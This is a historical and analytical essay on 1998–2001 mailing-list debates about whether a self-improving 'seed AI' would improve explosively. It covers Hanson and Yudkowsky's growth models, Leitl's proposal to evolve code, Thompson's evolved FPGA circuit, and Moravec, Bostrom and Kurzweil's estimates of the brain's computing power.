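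The two men also drew opposite lessons from Eurisko. Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was wrong, and cited the poor progress of Cyc, Lenat's project to collect that knowledge.

### Jumps in evolution and culture

Although Yudkowsky had ruled out analogies, he used several. He cited punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species stay much the same for very long periods and then change quickly. He described the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, as a very sharp event. He also claimed that each technological aid to intelligence, such as writing or printing, had sharply shortened the time between advances.

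Hanson accepted that some breakthroughs may have happened quickly compared with a million years. But he thought they had changed how fast growth could go without causing a sudden jump in the level already reached. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. This history suggests that growth may speed up again, but Hanson thought it fell far short of supporting "AI gods in a few weeks". He also rejected the claim that self-enhancement had no precedent, because a culture can change itself by changing what its adults teach the young.

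Yudkowsky answered that evolution had made humans smarter, and smarter humans had then produced more culture and more people, but their intelligence had not gone on to increase itself. This is a real difference from a seed AI, which would be able to rewrite its own basic design. Human cultures had improved their teaching and tools but had not changed the basic design of the brain.

Yudkowsky had also found a press summary of work by a biologist named Orr, who held that adaptation involves a few major mutations and many more minor ones. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 23 September, Hanson said the paper assumed that the best possible form for a species changes suddenly and then stays fixed while the species adapts. Adaptation then resembles climbing a hill, with large moves early and smaller ones near the top. Hanson said that this did not settle whether big wins occur, since the size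 of the steps depends on how quickly the environment changes. He then applied the model to AI. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted that evening, Hanson wrote that researchers had come across the big ideas early and found new ones less and less often, though some ideas had to wait for faster computers.

### The growth equation

Yudkowsky's best argument for a jump did not depend on history. On 10 September he wrote it as the equation y′ = P(y), where y is the program's ability and y′ is the rate at which that ability grows. For a seed AI, the rate depends on y itself, whereas for humans it had depended on something outside their intelligence, such as evolution or technology.

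The equation says very little until someone specifies P. A simple choice is

y′ = 0.1 · y^a,

with time in years and y = 1 at the start. Ability then begins to grow at 10% a year, whatever the value of a. The exponent a determines what happens to the rate as ability rises. When y doubles, the rate rises by a factor of about 1.4 if a = 0.5, doubles if a = 1, and quadruples if a = 2.

For a = 1, the solution is the familiar exponential curve, y = e^(0.1t). For any other value it is

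y = [1 + 0.1(1 − a)t]^(1/(1 − a)).

With a = 0.5, this becomes y = (1 + 0.05t)², and after nine years y is 1.45², or about 2.1. With a = 2, it becomes y = 1/(1 − 0.1t). After nine years y is 10, and at year ten the denominator reaches zero and y becomes infinite. This equation describes a runaway, but it must stop applying before year ten because no real machine can reach an infinite y.

| Value of a | y at year 3 | y at year 6 | y at year 9 | When y becomes infinite |
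|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.69 | 2.10 | Never |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.46 | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.36 | 1.86 | 2.57 | Year 100 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 10.00 | Year 10 |

All four programs enhance themselves and satisfy y′ = P(y), so feedback alone doesn't imply a sudden jump. It is also hard to tell early on which curve a program is following, because after three years the results differ by less than a tenth. Even a value of a above 1 may make little difference for a long time. With a = 1.1, ability eventually grows far faster than an ordinary exponential, but at year nine it is barely ahead.

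Yudkowsky disagreed, claiming in a message of 24 September that for any reasonable function the solution is "either flat or sharp". With a = 0.5 it is neither, since y reaches 4 after twenty years and 36 after a hundred. His own examples also counted against the claim. He said that technology developed by people of constant intelligence follows t′ = t, which gives steady exponential growth. If technology also raised intelligence, he thought t′ = e^t was more realistic, which makes t infinite in a finite time. The outcome changed because he chose a different function, and he gave no measurement to support that choice.

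An introductory essay by Yudkowsky described a case that corresponds to a = 2. Computers as intelligent as humans take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, so the total time never exceeds four years. On 18 September, Hanson quoted it as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He objected that the number of people had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computer hardware improved. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario to illustrate feedback, not to describe a plausible course of events.

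He didn't expect a real AI to follow y′ = P(y) either, and said he would bet all his worldly possessions against it. He called the equation an analogy that showed the flaws in other analogies. He based his actual forecast on how he imagined his design would behave. He expected its main gap to be forming symbols, and its main bottleneck after that to be designing program architecture, the way the parts of a program fit together. Once past this bottleneck, it would reach human intelligence and then, he guessed, jump very far above it.

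### Why should the curve bend upwards?

By 24 September Hanson had told Yudkowsky that the argument from feedback seemed "muddled", because people had lived with positive feedback for a long time without any such break. Yudkowsky replied by defining *power* as the raw speed of the hardware, *optimization* as the speed and size of the code, and *intelligence* as the ability to do interesting things with code or to invent technologies such as nanotechnology. A small total gain meant the program had hit a bottleneck, and a large one meant it had broken through. He also asked how much of *Coding a Transhuman AI* Hanson had actually read.

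Hanson said he had read all of it, and he translated the argument into equations. The program could work on its power P, its optimization O or its intelligence I, and the functions A, B and C gave its rate of success at each. Yudkowsky accepted the translation with a minor reservation about notation. He added that A would probably stay at zero until after a breakthrough, because he did not think the program could yet do hardware research.

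This left C, the rate at which the program raises its own intelligence. Yudkowsky treated it as a series of steps, each adding to the intelligence that produces the next. On 25 September he wrote that he could see no realistic way to get steady progress from such a series, because a program can't apply the same optimisation trick repeatedly. A small gain would probably produce no further gains, while a large one might let the program redesign itself substantially and make another large gain.

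Hanson replied that the answer depended on the shape of C. If C is concave in I, meaning that extra intelligence adds less and less to the rate of improvement, growth is slower than exponential. If C is convex, so that extra intelligence adds more and more, growth is faster than exponential, though it may still be very slow for a long time. He asked why a strongly convex C was more realistic. In the simple equation above, a strongly convex C means that a is well above 1.

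Hanson then modeled the program as having a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or raises its ability by 10%. As its ability grows, it can evaluate and implement any one idea faster. But it starts with the easiest and most promising ideas, so it later has to evaluate more of them to find one that works, and each takes more work to implement.

This model gives a rough meaning to a. Suppose the program works at a speed proportional to y and at first has one successful idea a year. If success never gets harder, a program with twice the ability has two successes a year, each adding 10% to a y that has already doubled, so a = 2. If the work behind each success grows in proportion to y, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, successes still come once a year, and a = 1. If the work grows faster, as y^1.5, then a = 0.5. The dispute was about whether problems would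 get harder more slowly than the program got better at solving them. Neither man had measured this for any program. Hanson argued from examples in schools, factories and chip design, where difficulty had kept pace with ability, and Yudkowsky argued from a design that nobody had built.

Yudkowsky replied on 27 September that this was "the kind of argument I wanted to hear". He agreed that a program with a fixed level of intelligence would behave as Hanson described, producing a spurt of ideas and then levelling off, as AM and Eurisko had. But he thought Hanson had modelled only one level in a series. If the spurt raised the program to a new level of intelligence, the process would begin again from there. Otherwise the program would stay where it was until a programmer improved it.

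He attributed the steady pace of human progress to the diversity of human minds. Physics has many ordinary researchers and an occasional genius, so neither breakthroughs nor bottlenecks last forever. An AI would be a single mind. He asked Hanson to imagine a world where all physicists have the same ability. They would not discover Newton's theory of gravity until all of them were Newtons, or move on to twentieth-century physics until all of them were Einsteins.

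Yudkowsky also thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if a program's progress were slow and steady on a human timescale, since computers and brains run at such different speeds. He expected each version to reach its full potential within hours or to need centuries. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would progress at the same pace as human researchers. It doesn't show that the program would keep improving, because it could make ever smaller gains for an afternoon and then stop.

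The same day, Hanson answered that programmers also have a ranked list of possible changes to a program's architecture and try the best ones first. Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, replied that he meant the levels through which the program would push itself. After each jump in intelligence, he argued, the program could draw up a new list, and if it couldn't, it had not jumped far enough. He conceded that each list probably behaved as Hanson said. He had sent this reply only to Hanson by mistake, and forwarded it to the Extropians mailing list on 1 October.

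On 28 September Hanson wrote that the discussion seemed to be "going in circles". He granted that the program could add new ideas and re-rank old ones, but said that many familiar kinds of growth also involved this and had rarely been faster than exponential. He accepted that explosive growth was always possible, and asked whether there were any arguments that this case should be different.

### More, Sullivan, Nielsen and Bostrom

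The other participants disputed different parts of the claim. More argued that even superfast minds of human quality would have to run experiments and wait for the results, find money, and cooperate with slower people and companies. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence but had not made anyone much smarter. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

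Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called More's objection the best one raised. He replied that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human, because it would also have a computer's speed. He compared it to the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, able to wonder about a move and have a million positions examined in a fraction of a second. He therefore expected the main bottleneck to come before human level, when the program had to understand its own architecture.

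Yudkowsky also made More's case stronger than More had, by suggesting that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence because any mind could get stuck there. He doubted this, because the process that wires the brain is much simpler than human thought, but he repeated several times that More could be right. He also reasoned that if a crude seed AI needed a hundred times the power of a human brain to match a human, then once it became as efficient as a brain, it would need only 1% of its hardware to think as well as before and could use the rest to improve. If it matched a human on a tenth of the brain's power, it would have no such reserve and might stay at human level for years. He thought it would stay there for ten years at most, but did not explain how he arrived at that figure.

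Damien Sullivan, a list member, questioned the feedback. Engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he doubted they could have built current chips without the earlier ones. Computers might next supply some of the ideas too, but he saw no reason why growth would then be explosive rather than exponential. This is Hanson's question about a, applied to a feedback loop that already existed.

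Most of what Yudkowsky wrote about Sullivan in *Singularity Analysis* concerned a different objection. Sullivan had argued that humans could in principle understand any process a computer can carry out by following each step on paper. Yudkowsky replied that a person might simulate a machine with 10^18 states this way but could never grasp its overall behaviour, since the brain has only about 10^14 synapses. Even if he was right that people might fail to understand a superhuman program, that has no bearing on how quickly one would arise.

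Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, doubted that superintelligent machines would necessarily dominate people, since they might want resources that humans do not use. He also thought people could make useful predictions about such machines, because physics and the theory of computation set limits that apply to any machine. Yudkowsky listed a separate niche among the reasons such minds might leave humanity alone, and gave a "moderate probability" to the idea that they would leave our universe. He maintained that humans would not be able to understand their inner workings.

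The philosopher Nick Bostrom found sudden progress plausible. He thought that with adequate hardware, methods such as neural networks might produce superintelligence in as little as a few years, though he said there was no way to be sure. He objected to making unpredictability part of the definition of a singularity, because he thought people could influence the values of the minds they created and a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. Yudkowsky also thought the jump might be sudden, but he expected arbitrary goals to be replaced by rationally justified ones as the program redesigned itself. He gave an 85% chance that this would become certain at some level of intelligence, at least for any seed AI that humans could design.

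### Analogy or design?

Hanson's analogies were the better guide to how fast a seed AI would improve. They came from processes that people had observed over decades or centuries, and in all of them the remaining problems had become harder as the problem-solvers improved. The analogies were not conclusive, because none of these processes included a mind that could rewrite its own basic design. Hanson's reading of history also allowed for another increase in growth rates. But he asked only for a reason to expect a seed AI to be an exception, and Yudkowsky mostly replied by describing again what would happen if it were one.

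An argument from design can be better than one from analogy when the designer understands the machine. An engineer who knows how each part of a new engine behaves can work out that it will outperform all earlier ones. Yudkowsky lacked this knowledge. By his own account, the formation of symbols was still a gap in the design, and his forecasts of the final jump were guesses. On 11 September he acknowledged that if the Singularity came through enhancement of human brains instead, both his description and his conclusions would be "totally irrelevant". A week later he nevertheless wrote that he could build a transhuman AI within five years, given a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and hardware equal to a human brain, and he believed the Singularity would happen because he personally thought he could do it.

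The design argument was more useful than Hanson's analogies for predicting where a program would get stuck. Symbol formation and architecture were specific obstacles, and a team that built the program could check whether it stalled there. The analogies gave a reason to expect progress to slow down, but no way to tell which part of the program would be responsible.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in 2008. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that both sides write down formal curves for the return on investment in intelligence and state which curves the historical record would rule out.

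## Could programmers write a mind by hand?

Yudkowsky based his forecast on a design, and programmers would have to write much of it before the program could take over the work. Eugene Leitl, another member of the Extropians list, thought they never would, and wrote in *RE: Singularity?* that "human-coded AI will never become relevant" (Leitl, 1999). He still expected AI to arrive. He thought it would be comparatively easy given suitable hardware, and very dangerous because it could build on its own progress. But he thought people could only set up the conditions for a mind to emerge, not write the whole of it themselves.

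Leitl was replying to Billy Brown, who had argued that if people could build intelligence with programming techniques they understood, an AI could understand its own workings too and would improve very fast. If intelligence needed structures that no human could follow, AI would advance slowly. Brown thought slow progress somewhat more likely. Leitl answered that a mind does not have to understand its own workings to be intelligent, and that evolution had apparently produced sentience without being sentient. He wanted to start from a small "evolvable nucleus" and let programs adapt to one another at very high speed.

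### Leitl's plan to evolve the code

Leitl made his case in May 2000, during the discussion of version 2.0a of Yudkowsky's design, which he admitted he had not yet read. He argued that evolution was the only general method of producing new methods that was known for certain to work. It had produced human intelligence, which is another such method, but people "don't come with a manual" and are hard to reverse-engineer. He also suspected that anyone who did reverse-engineer the brain would find an evolutionary process running at a low level, so it seemed prudent to him to start with one.

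A random change to a program usually breaks it, so Leitl proposed to first evolve the *mutation function*, the procedure that makes the changes. A computer would hold a population of small machine-code programs that alter other programs. It would run them inside a simulated machine, where a crash does no harm, and remove any that reached outside their memory or ran for too long. The survivors would go on altering one another until some had become good at making changes that leave a program working. Evolution could then start on the real task. The process would have to begin again for each new kind of code or hardware.

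Matt Gingell liked the idea and explained why it might work. He wrote that if each leg's length has its own gene, a mutation in one leaves the animal walking in circles, whereas a mutation in a single gene for both legs makes the animal taller or shorter but still able to walk. Similarly, in code, replacing a call to a routine named Build_Nest with a call to Dig_Hole is more likely to give a useful program than changing the numerical address of a jump. Lenat had met the same problem in Eurisko's long rules. He and his colleagues had mostly fixed it by hand, but Leitl wanted the computer to do it.

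### Thompson's tone discriminator

As evidence, Leitl mentioned circuits that evolution had produced on *field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs), chips whose logic cells and wiring change when a computer loads a new configuration. He said the evolved circuits were tangles of feedback loops and used far fewer parts than a human designer would need for the same job. He named no experiment, but the description fits the work of Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) presents this work as the first case of evolution applied directly to the configuration of an FPGA.

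Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), he used a Xilinx XC6216 chip with no clock and no external components. A designer would normally use a clock to time the incoming wave. *Creatures from primordial silicone*, a popular article on the experiment, adds that evolution was limited to 100 logic cells, which seemed to make the task impossible for a human.

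McDaniel lists the settings in slides that share the title of Thompson's paper. A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit, and each generation had 50 strings. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played the tones and scored the output. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and offspring filled the other 49 places. On average, the fittest string had twice as many offspring as the median string. Parents exchanged parts of their strings with a probability of 0.7, and mutation changed an average of 2.7 bits in each string.

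By generation 220 the chip was only copying its input, according to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*. Around generation 650 it began to respond to the lower tone, and after just over 4,000 generations it gave zero volts for one tone and five volts for the other without fail. *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?* puts the length of the run at 3,500 generations and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) puts it at 5,000, perhaps because they count to different points in the same run. At 50 circuits per generation, the run took 175,000 to 250,000 tests, while there were about 10^542 possible strings.

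The circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. It also exploited manufacturing quirks of the one chip it had evolved on, so it could not simply be copied to another. When Thompson disabled cells that had no connection to the main circuit, he found that some of them mattered. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* explains that evolution had used a subtle electromagnetic coupling between parts of the chip, which a human designer would not have considered.

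This is good evidence that evolution can find designs that people would miss. The failure to transfer is partly a fault of the test, since Thompson scored every circuit on one chip in one room. A broader test would have needed more chips, temperatures and time. The circuit was also very hard to explain, although it had only 100 cells. That would not have troubled Leitl, but it is a serious problem for a seed AI, which has to read its own code to improve it.

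### Why the method had not scaled

Leitl acknowledged in the same message that evolution had not yet scaled to highly complex tasks. In May 2001 he wrote that existing evolutionary programs were "essentially a weakly biased random search". He said researchers used toy populations and too few generations, and fixed the mutation function in advance. He believed that in living things the mutation function and the genetic material had evolved together until most changes became harmless, though he called this pure speculation. He thought it might take several decades of hard work to overcome these limits.

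Anders Sandberg, a list member who had experimented with evolving neural networks, had already worked out why Leitl's remedy would need so much computation. Testing N mutation functions on a population of M programs, with each evaluation repeated k times because luck affects the results, takes kNM evaluations per generation of mutation functions. With 100 mutation functions, 100 programs and ten repeats, that is 100,000 evaluations, and evolving the process that evolves the mutation functions would multiply the number again. In his reply, Leitl proposed clusters of computers and evolvable hardware. Sandberg's own attempts had convinced him that more computing power would help but not be enough, because a mutation function that suits one problem may not suit another.

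Samantha Atkins also objected that nobody could replay evolution from bacteria to humans without enormous computing power. Leitl answered that he could skip the bacteria and start with simple artificial nerve networks. But he conceded that he would need "a really really large computer" just to find an efficient way to mutate them, and suggested using every machine on the internet in fifteen to twenty years' time. Testing would then take more computing power as the creatures became smarter.

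Hugo de Garis's work came closest to a project of this kind. He was trying to evolve circuits on custom FPGA hardware to control a small robot. Leitl admired the approach in October 2000 but thought the hardware puny and the outcome far from certain. In his own recipe, the genome would encode the behaviour of simple units, their initial wiring, the machinery that produces the wiring, and the mutation function itself. He expected to revise the recipe several times. Leitl was therefore no nearer to a working mind than Yudkowsky was, and he set no date for one.

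### Who decides which program is better?

Evolution also needs a test that selects the better variants. Dan Fabulich pointed out that a computer can breed vehicle designs because it can measure how aerodynamic each one is. Rules for living are much harder to score. He asked how many operations it would take to evaluate the rule that honesty is the best policy, and whether 10^21 would be enough. He compared the problem to making good coffee, the example Finney had used against the codic cortex two days earlier.

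Rob Harris had made a more sweeping version of this objection in November 1999. He thought of a seed AI as an imitation of the evolution of life. Harris (1999) argued that the first replicating molecules needed materials to copy themselves, and the more elaborate ones needed more, so they competed for resources and became more complex. Resources don't matter to a computer program, he argued, so a programmer has to specify by hand what counts as success, and needs a particular task in mind to do so. Harris saw no reason why the result should be better than an ordinary program written for the same task.

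Thompson's circuit had already disproved this last claim, at least for small problems. The rest of the argument is sound, but it applies to Leitl's plan and not to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky agreed that a system needs to be told what to do, and said that a seed AI would improve by understanding its source code. Harris asked how anyone would make a program "understand". Yudkowsky referred him to the section of his design on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. Harris's question was the right one, because Yudkowsky's plan could do without an evolutionary test only if the program could understand its code.

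### Evolution inside the parts

Yudkowsky saw a limited role for evolution. In September 1998, when Hanson suggested that AIs would be subject to natural selection like everything else, Yudkowsky replied that he would use evolving processes only inside the program, to supply intuitions or help form symbols. These processes had to be small so that the program could breed a large population of them. He did not think it plausible that anyone would have the computing power to run a thousand evolving seed AIs before they had enough to build one that enhanced itself.

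Yudkowsky's comparison of computing needs is fair. Running a thousand copies takes a thousand times the computing power of running one, and if computers double in speed every eighteen months, they will take about fifteen more years to reach that. Sandberg, who did not favour hand-coding, also thought evolution was excellent for specialised modules but poor for ill-defined problems. But the comparison only matters if somebody can write the first seed AI.

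Yudkowsky also preferred written code because he wanted thought to be built from something that both the programmers and the AI could understand. In version 2.2 of the design, he complained that neural networks are very hard to understand, debug or sensibly modify (passages collected in Fehlinger, 2001, *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*). He also warned that designers who forgot to allow for an ability such as expectation or comparison might have to redesign every component or start again. To avoid this, they would need to know in advance everything a mind requires. Evolution does not need that knowledge, which is Leitl's best argument against hand design, and Yudkowsky never directly answered it.

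Later research bore out the doubts about evolution more than Leitl's hopes for it. *Going back to our roots*, a review of computing methods inspired by biology, reported "huge problems" in evolving circuits, even ones that engineers of the time would have considered small. According to *Evolving inductive generalization via genetic self-assembly* (2007), genetic algorithms had found circuits for multiplying only very small numbers. The researchers got past this limit by evolving small blocks that assemble themselves into multipliers of any size. This supports Leitl and Gingell's claim that the representation mattered most. But multiplication has easily checked answers and is so regular that the same block can be reused many times, and there is no sign that a mind has either property.

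Software proved even harder to evolve, and by 2018 nobody had evolved a substantial program from scratch without human help. Becker and Gottschlich's system AI Programmer took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and more than six million to produce one that printed "I love all humans". A large program also has to behave correctly in every situation its users may create, so a test for it can be as hard to write as the program itself.

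Evolution has done better when it starts from code that people have written. In *VPR-Evolve* (2026), software agents drive the evolution of code inside an existing tool that lays out circuits on FPGAs. The researchers took versions that had evolved on one circuit design and ran them unchanged on others, and 17 of the 19 completed transfers gave better results than the standard tool. The improvements were therefore mostly general, unlike Thompson's circuit, which was tied to one chip. Evolution was also improving a program with a clear score, which is close to the limited role that Yudkowsky had given it in 1998.

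### Gingell's infant

Programmers could also write a program that learns the rest from experience. Yudkowsky had warned that a copy of everything in the human genome might do nothing but burble for its first year, as babies do. Gingell thought this infant-like state was the right place to start. In his first response to version 2.0a, he proposed connecting a powerful learning system to raw pixel data and letting it develop its own idea of an object. It would also have to discover for itself which sensor belonged to which limb, how cause and effect work, that objects are permanent, and how to plan. Once such a machine existed, he wrote, general intelligence would be solved and the rewriting of source code would be "a historical footnote".

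Fabulich answered that this method would take millions of years and many trials to produce a useful program, and that anyone who wanted to finish before nanotechnology arrived should follow Yudkowsky. Gingell replied that learning is not blind search, since a child stops touching a hot stove after one or two burns, without trying thousands of random strategies.

Fabulich said that was possible only because evolution had already given the child a great deal of knowledge. He cited experiments in which babies a few months old were surprised when objects vanished or moved without being pushed. Programmers would have to supply this knowledge, he said, or the AI would need evolutionary time to acquire it. Gingell pointed out that the experiments did not settle the matter, since a few months is also long enough to learn. He was confident that, with a computer as powerful as a brain, he could extract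 a reasonable theory of objects from raw sense data in that time. He added that an artificial mind need not resemble a natural one, just as Concorde flies without feathers or flapping wings.

The comparison with Concorde also weakens Leitl's case, because engineers learned to build aircraft without evolving them. They could do so because they had a theory of flight and could test a wing in a wind tunnel. Neither Gingell nor Yudkowsky had a comparable theory of intelligence. But if Gingell was right, programmers had less to design, because they needed to find only one general method of learning and did not have to know most of what the finished mind would know. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who also expected machines to reach human intelligence, took a similar view in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He rejected both programming a mind link by link and waiting for one huge genetic algorithm to produce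 it. He argued that the brain's initial design is not extremely complex, and that its connections then organise themselves as a person experiences the world.

Fabulich made a good point in his next message, that a seed AI was supposed to do things babies cannot, such as observe its own thoughts in useful detail and improve them. A system that had learned everything from pixels might be intelligent and still be unable to do this. Systems that learn from data have since gone much further than hand-written minds. But in May 2000 Gingell had no program to show, and he had written the day before that only time would tell who got there first.

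### Fehlinger on symbols

Jim Fehlinger doubted that Yudkowsky had decided what the programmers were supposed to write. In April 2001 he argued that older AI programs such as Eurisko worked entirely on symbols and sentences. Neuroscientists such as Gerald Edelman had come to regard language as a kind of shorthand, which works because speakers have similar bodies, brains and experiences. A Chinese character looks the same to everyone, but it means something only to a person who has learned to read it. If knowledge lies mostly in this background of body, brain and experience, programmers cannot capture it by writing sentences or definitions.

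Fehlinger could not tell whether Yudkowsky's design took the symbolic approach, and quoted passages that supported each reading. Yudkowsky mocked older programs in which a bare label, "light-bulb", stood for everything people know about light bulbs. But he also wrote that where evolution had taken millions of years to produce a feature of the mind, the AI's designers would "sit down and write the code". Fehlinger suspected that Yudkowsky knew the symbolic approach was in trouble but clung to it because a self-improving program needs source code that it can improve.

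Yudkowsky replied that he was "well out of" the old debate about symbols. His design was neither symbolic nor a neural network. Code would produce sensory modalities, which would produce concepts. Concepts would combine into thoughts, and thoughts would make up intelligence. For example, a person who hears "green hotdog" calls up a hotdog and modifies it with "green". The label is only the means of producing the resulting picture in the visual cortex.

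This answers the charge that Yudkowsky wanted to build a mind out of sentences. It does not explain how a program would get from modalities to concepts, which in 1998 he had called the major gap in his design. Fehlinger, who described himself as an amateur, replied that the debate was far from settled and that nobody could make a serious contribution to AI while staying out of it. He found the layers too static, because in the brain every level keeps adjusting to all the others. He also warned that Yudkowsky's longing for the Singularity might be affecting his judgement.

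Fehlinger offered no design of his own, but he thought a mind probably needed a body. Hal Finney objected that paralysed people still learn to speak and understand, and that foals run with the herd within hours of birth, before experience can have taught them much. Fehlinger answered that the experience of a species, stored in its genes, counts as well. That makes his position more plausible but also brings it close to Fabulich's, since somebody would then have to give the AI a substitute for that inheritance.

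In his second reply, Yudkowsky said he knew the question was open. He had read the main arguments at about fifteen and had grown tired of people who thought one major trick had to be the whole answer. He said a mind needed "lots and lots of major tricks", and even someone who had many of them could not be sure of having them all. If his model turned out to need another layer, he would add one. This was sensible for a researcher, but it made a short schedule harder to defend. In January he had said he knew how to build a seed AI on a cluster of ordinary computers, but by April he was saying that no designer could tell whether the list of necessary parts was complete. He also warned in his own document that a missing part might mean starting again from scratch.

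## Were computers fast enough?

To judge Yudkowsky's plan to use a cluster of ordinary computers, or Leitl's to use the whole internet, a reader had to know how much computing power a mind requires. Several people had published estimates, which both doubters and believers could use. Doubters could argue that if computers in 1998 were 100,000 times too slow, no small team was about to succeed. Believers could answer that the same shortfall explained why AI had disappointed people for forty years, and point out that computers were getting faster at a rate anyone could extrapolate.

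Many others started from or disputed an estimate by Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University. It appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which Bostrom (1998) advertised to the Extropians list on 23 March in *ANNOUNCEMENT*.

### From the retina to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it fairly well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying signals about edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images per second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. To match the retina, a computer must therefore carry out

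1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second.

Moravec estimated that matching the human retina would take 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

The sizes he gave do not quite lead to that ratio. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is therefore at least 30,000 times as large. The ratio reaches 100,000 only if the retina covers about 0.3 square centimetres, which his description allows but does not state. At a ratio of 30,000, matching the brain would take 30 million MIPS, which brings the date forward by less than three years if computers double in speed every 18 months.

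Moravec's larger assumption was that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, wrote that the article had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but did not deal with obvious objections. Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. Moravec replied that the retina was indeed untypical, but that the error could go either way. The retina might have evolved to do extra computation because it is so important and thin, or better solutions might have evolved where the tissue did not have to be transparent.

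Sandberg also preferred to compare the brain and retina by number of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, and he concluded that Moravec's total might be ten to a hundred times too small. But a smaller ratio than Moravec's gives a smaller total, of 1 to 10 million MIPS. Moravec defended volume as the better measure, since one large neuron may do the work of many small ones, but did not mention Sandberg's error. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, thought structures inside each neuron might raise the estimate by at least a factor of a hundred. Moravec replied that he had started from what the whole retina does, so his figure already covered anything happening inside its cells.

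Moravec offered Deep Blue as an independent check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. It examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He considered it plausible that Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue narrowly beat in 1997, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain's capacity were 10 billion MIPS, an efficiency of one three-thousandth would be just as consistent with the result.

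### Turning the estimate into a date

A 1,000-MIPS computer falls short of 100 million MIPS by a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 doublings. Counting from 1998, computers would close that gap by about 2023 if their power doubled every 18 months, or by about 2015 if it doubled every 12 months. Moravec said that the doubling time had been 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to have fallen to 12 months. He still forecast only that home computers would have that much power "before 2030", considerably later than the faster rate implies.

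In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second, as the lower end of a range. For the upper end, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17, a thousand times the lower figure. Bostrom also considered a different machine, the world's fastest supercomputer, which already ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, though he thought AI researchers might wait up to another ten years for access to such a machine.

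Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, took the question to a wider public. His figure, which he repeated in Edge's *The Singularity*, was 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or 200 for each of about a hundred trillion connections. He thought a thousand dollars would buy that much computing in about twenty years. He had used the same figure in an earlier essay, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, when he expected a "personal neural computer" to reach it by 2012, which was also about twenty years away at the time.

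Sandberg's commentary contained a fourth estimate. He grouped the neurons of the cortex into 10^8 columns, each linked to about 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals per second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

The dates in the table come from applying the same method to every estimate, starting with a 1,000-MIPS computer in 1998. The method counts operations, calculations and instructions as equal, which is only roughly true.

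| Estimate | Operations per second | Date, doubling every 12 months | Date, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled by Sandberg's neuron count | 10^12 to 10^13 | 2008 to 2011 | 2013 to 2018 |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 2015 | 2023 |
| Sandberg, from links between columns | 10^16 | 2021 | 2033 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 2022 | 2034 |
| Bostrom's upper figure | 10^17 | 2025 | 2038 |

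A hundredfold difference in the estimate of the brain's computing power is 6.6 doublings, so it moves the forecast date by about seven years at the faster doubling rate and ten at the slower. That error is tolerable in a mid-century forecast, but it is longer than the whole schedule of a project due to finish in 2008.

Using a hundred times as much hardware would bring the date forward by the same seven to ten years. On Moravec's estimate, at the faster rate, a cluster of 100 ordinary computers would match a brain in 2008, the year Yudkowsky gave in January 2001 for the Singularity. But the machines would have to work together almost perfectly. In 1992 Moravec had tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Communication between them was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, about twice the 20 MIPS his desktop workstation delivered.

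### Was speed what had held AI back?

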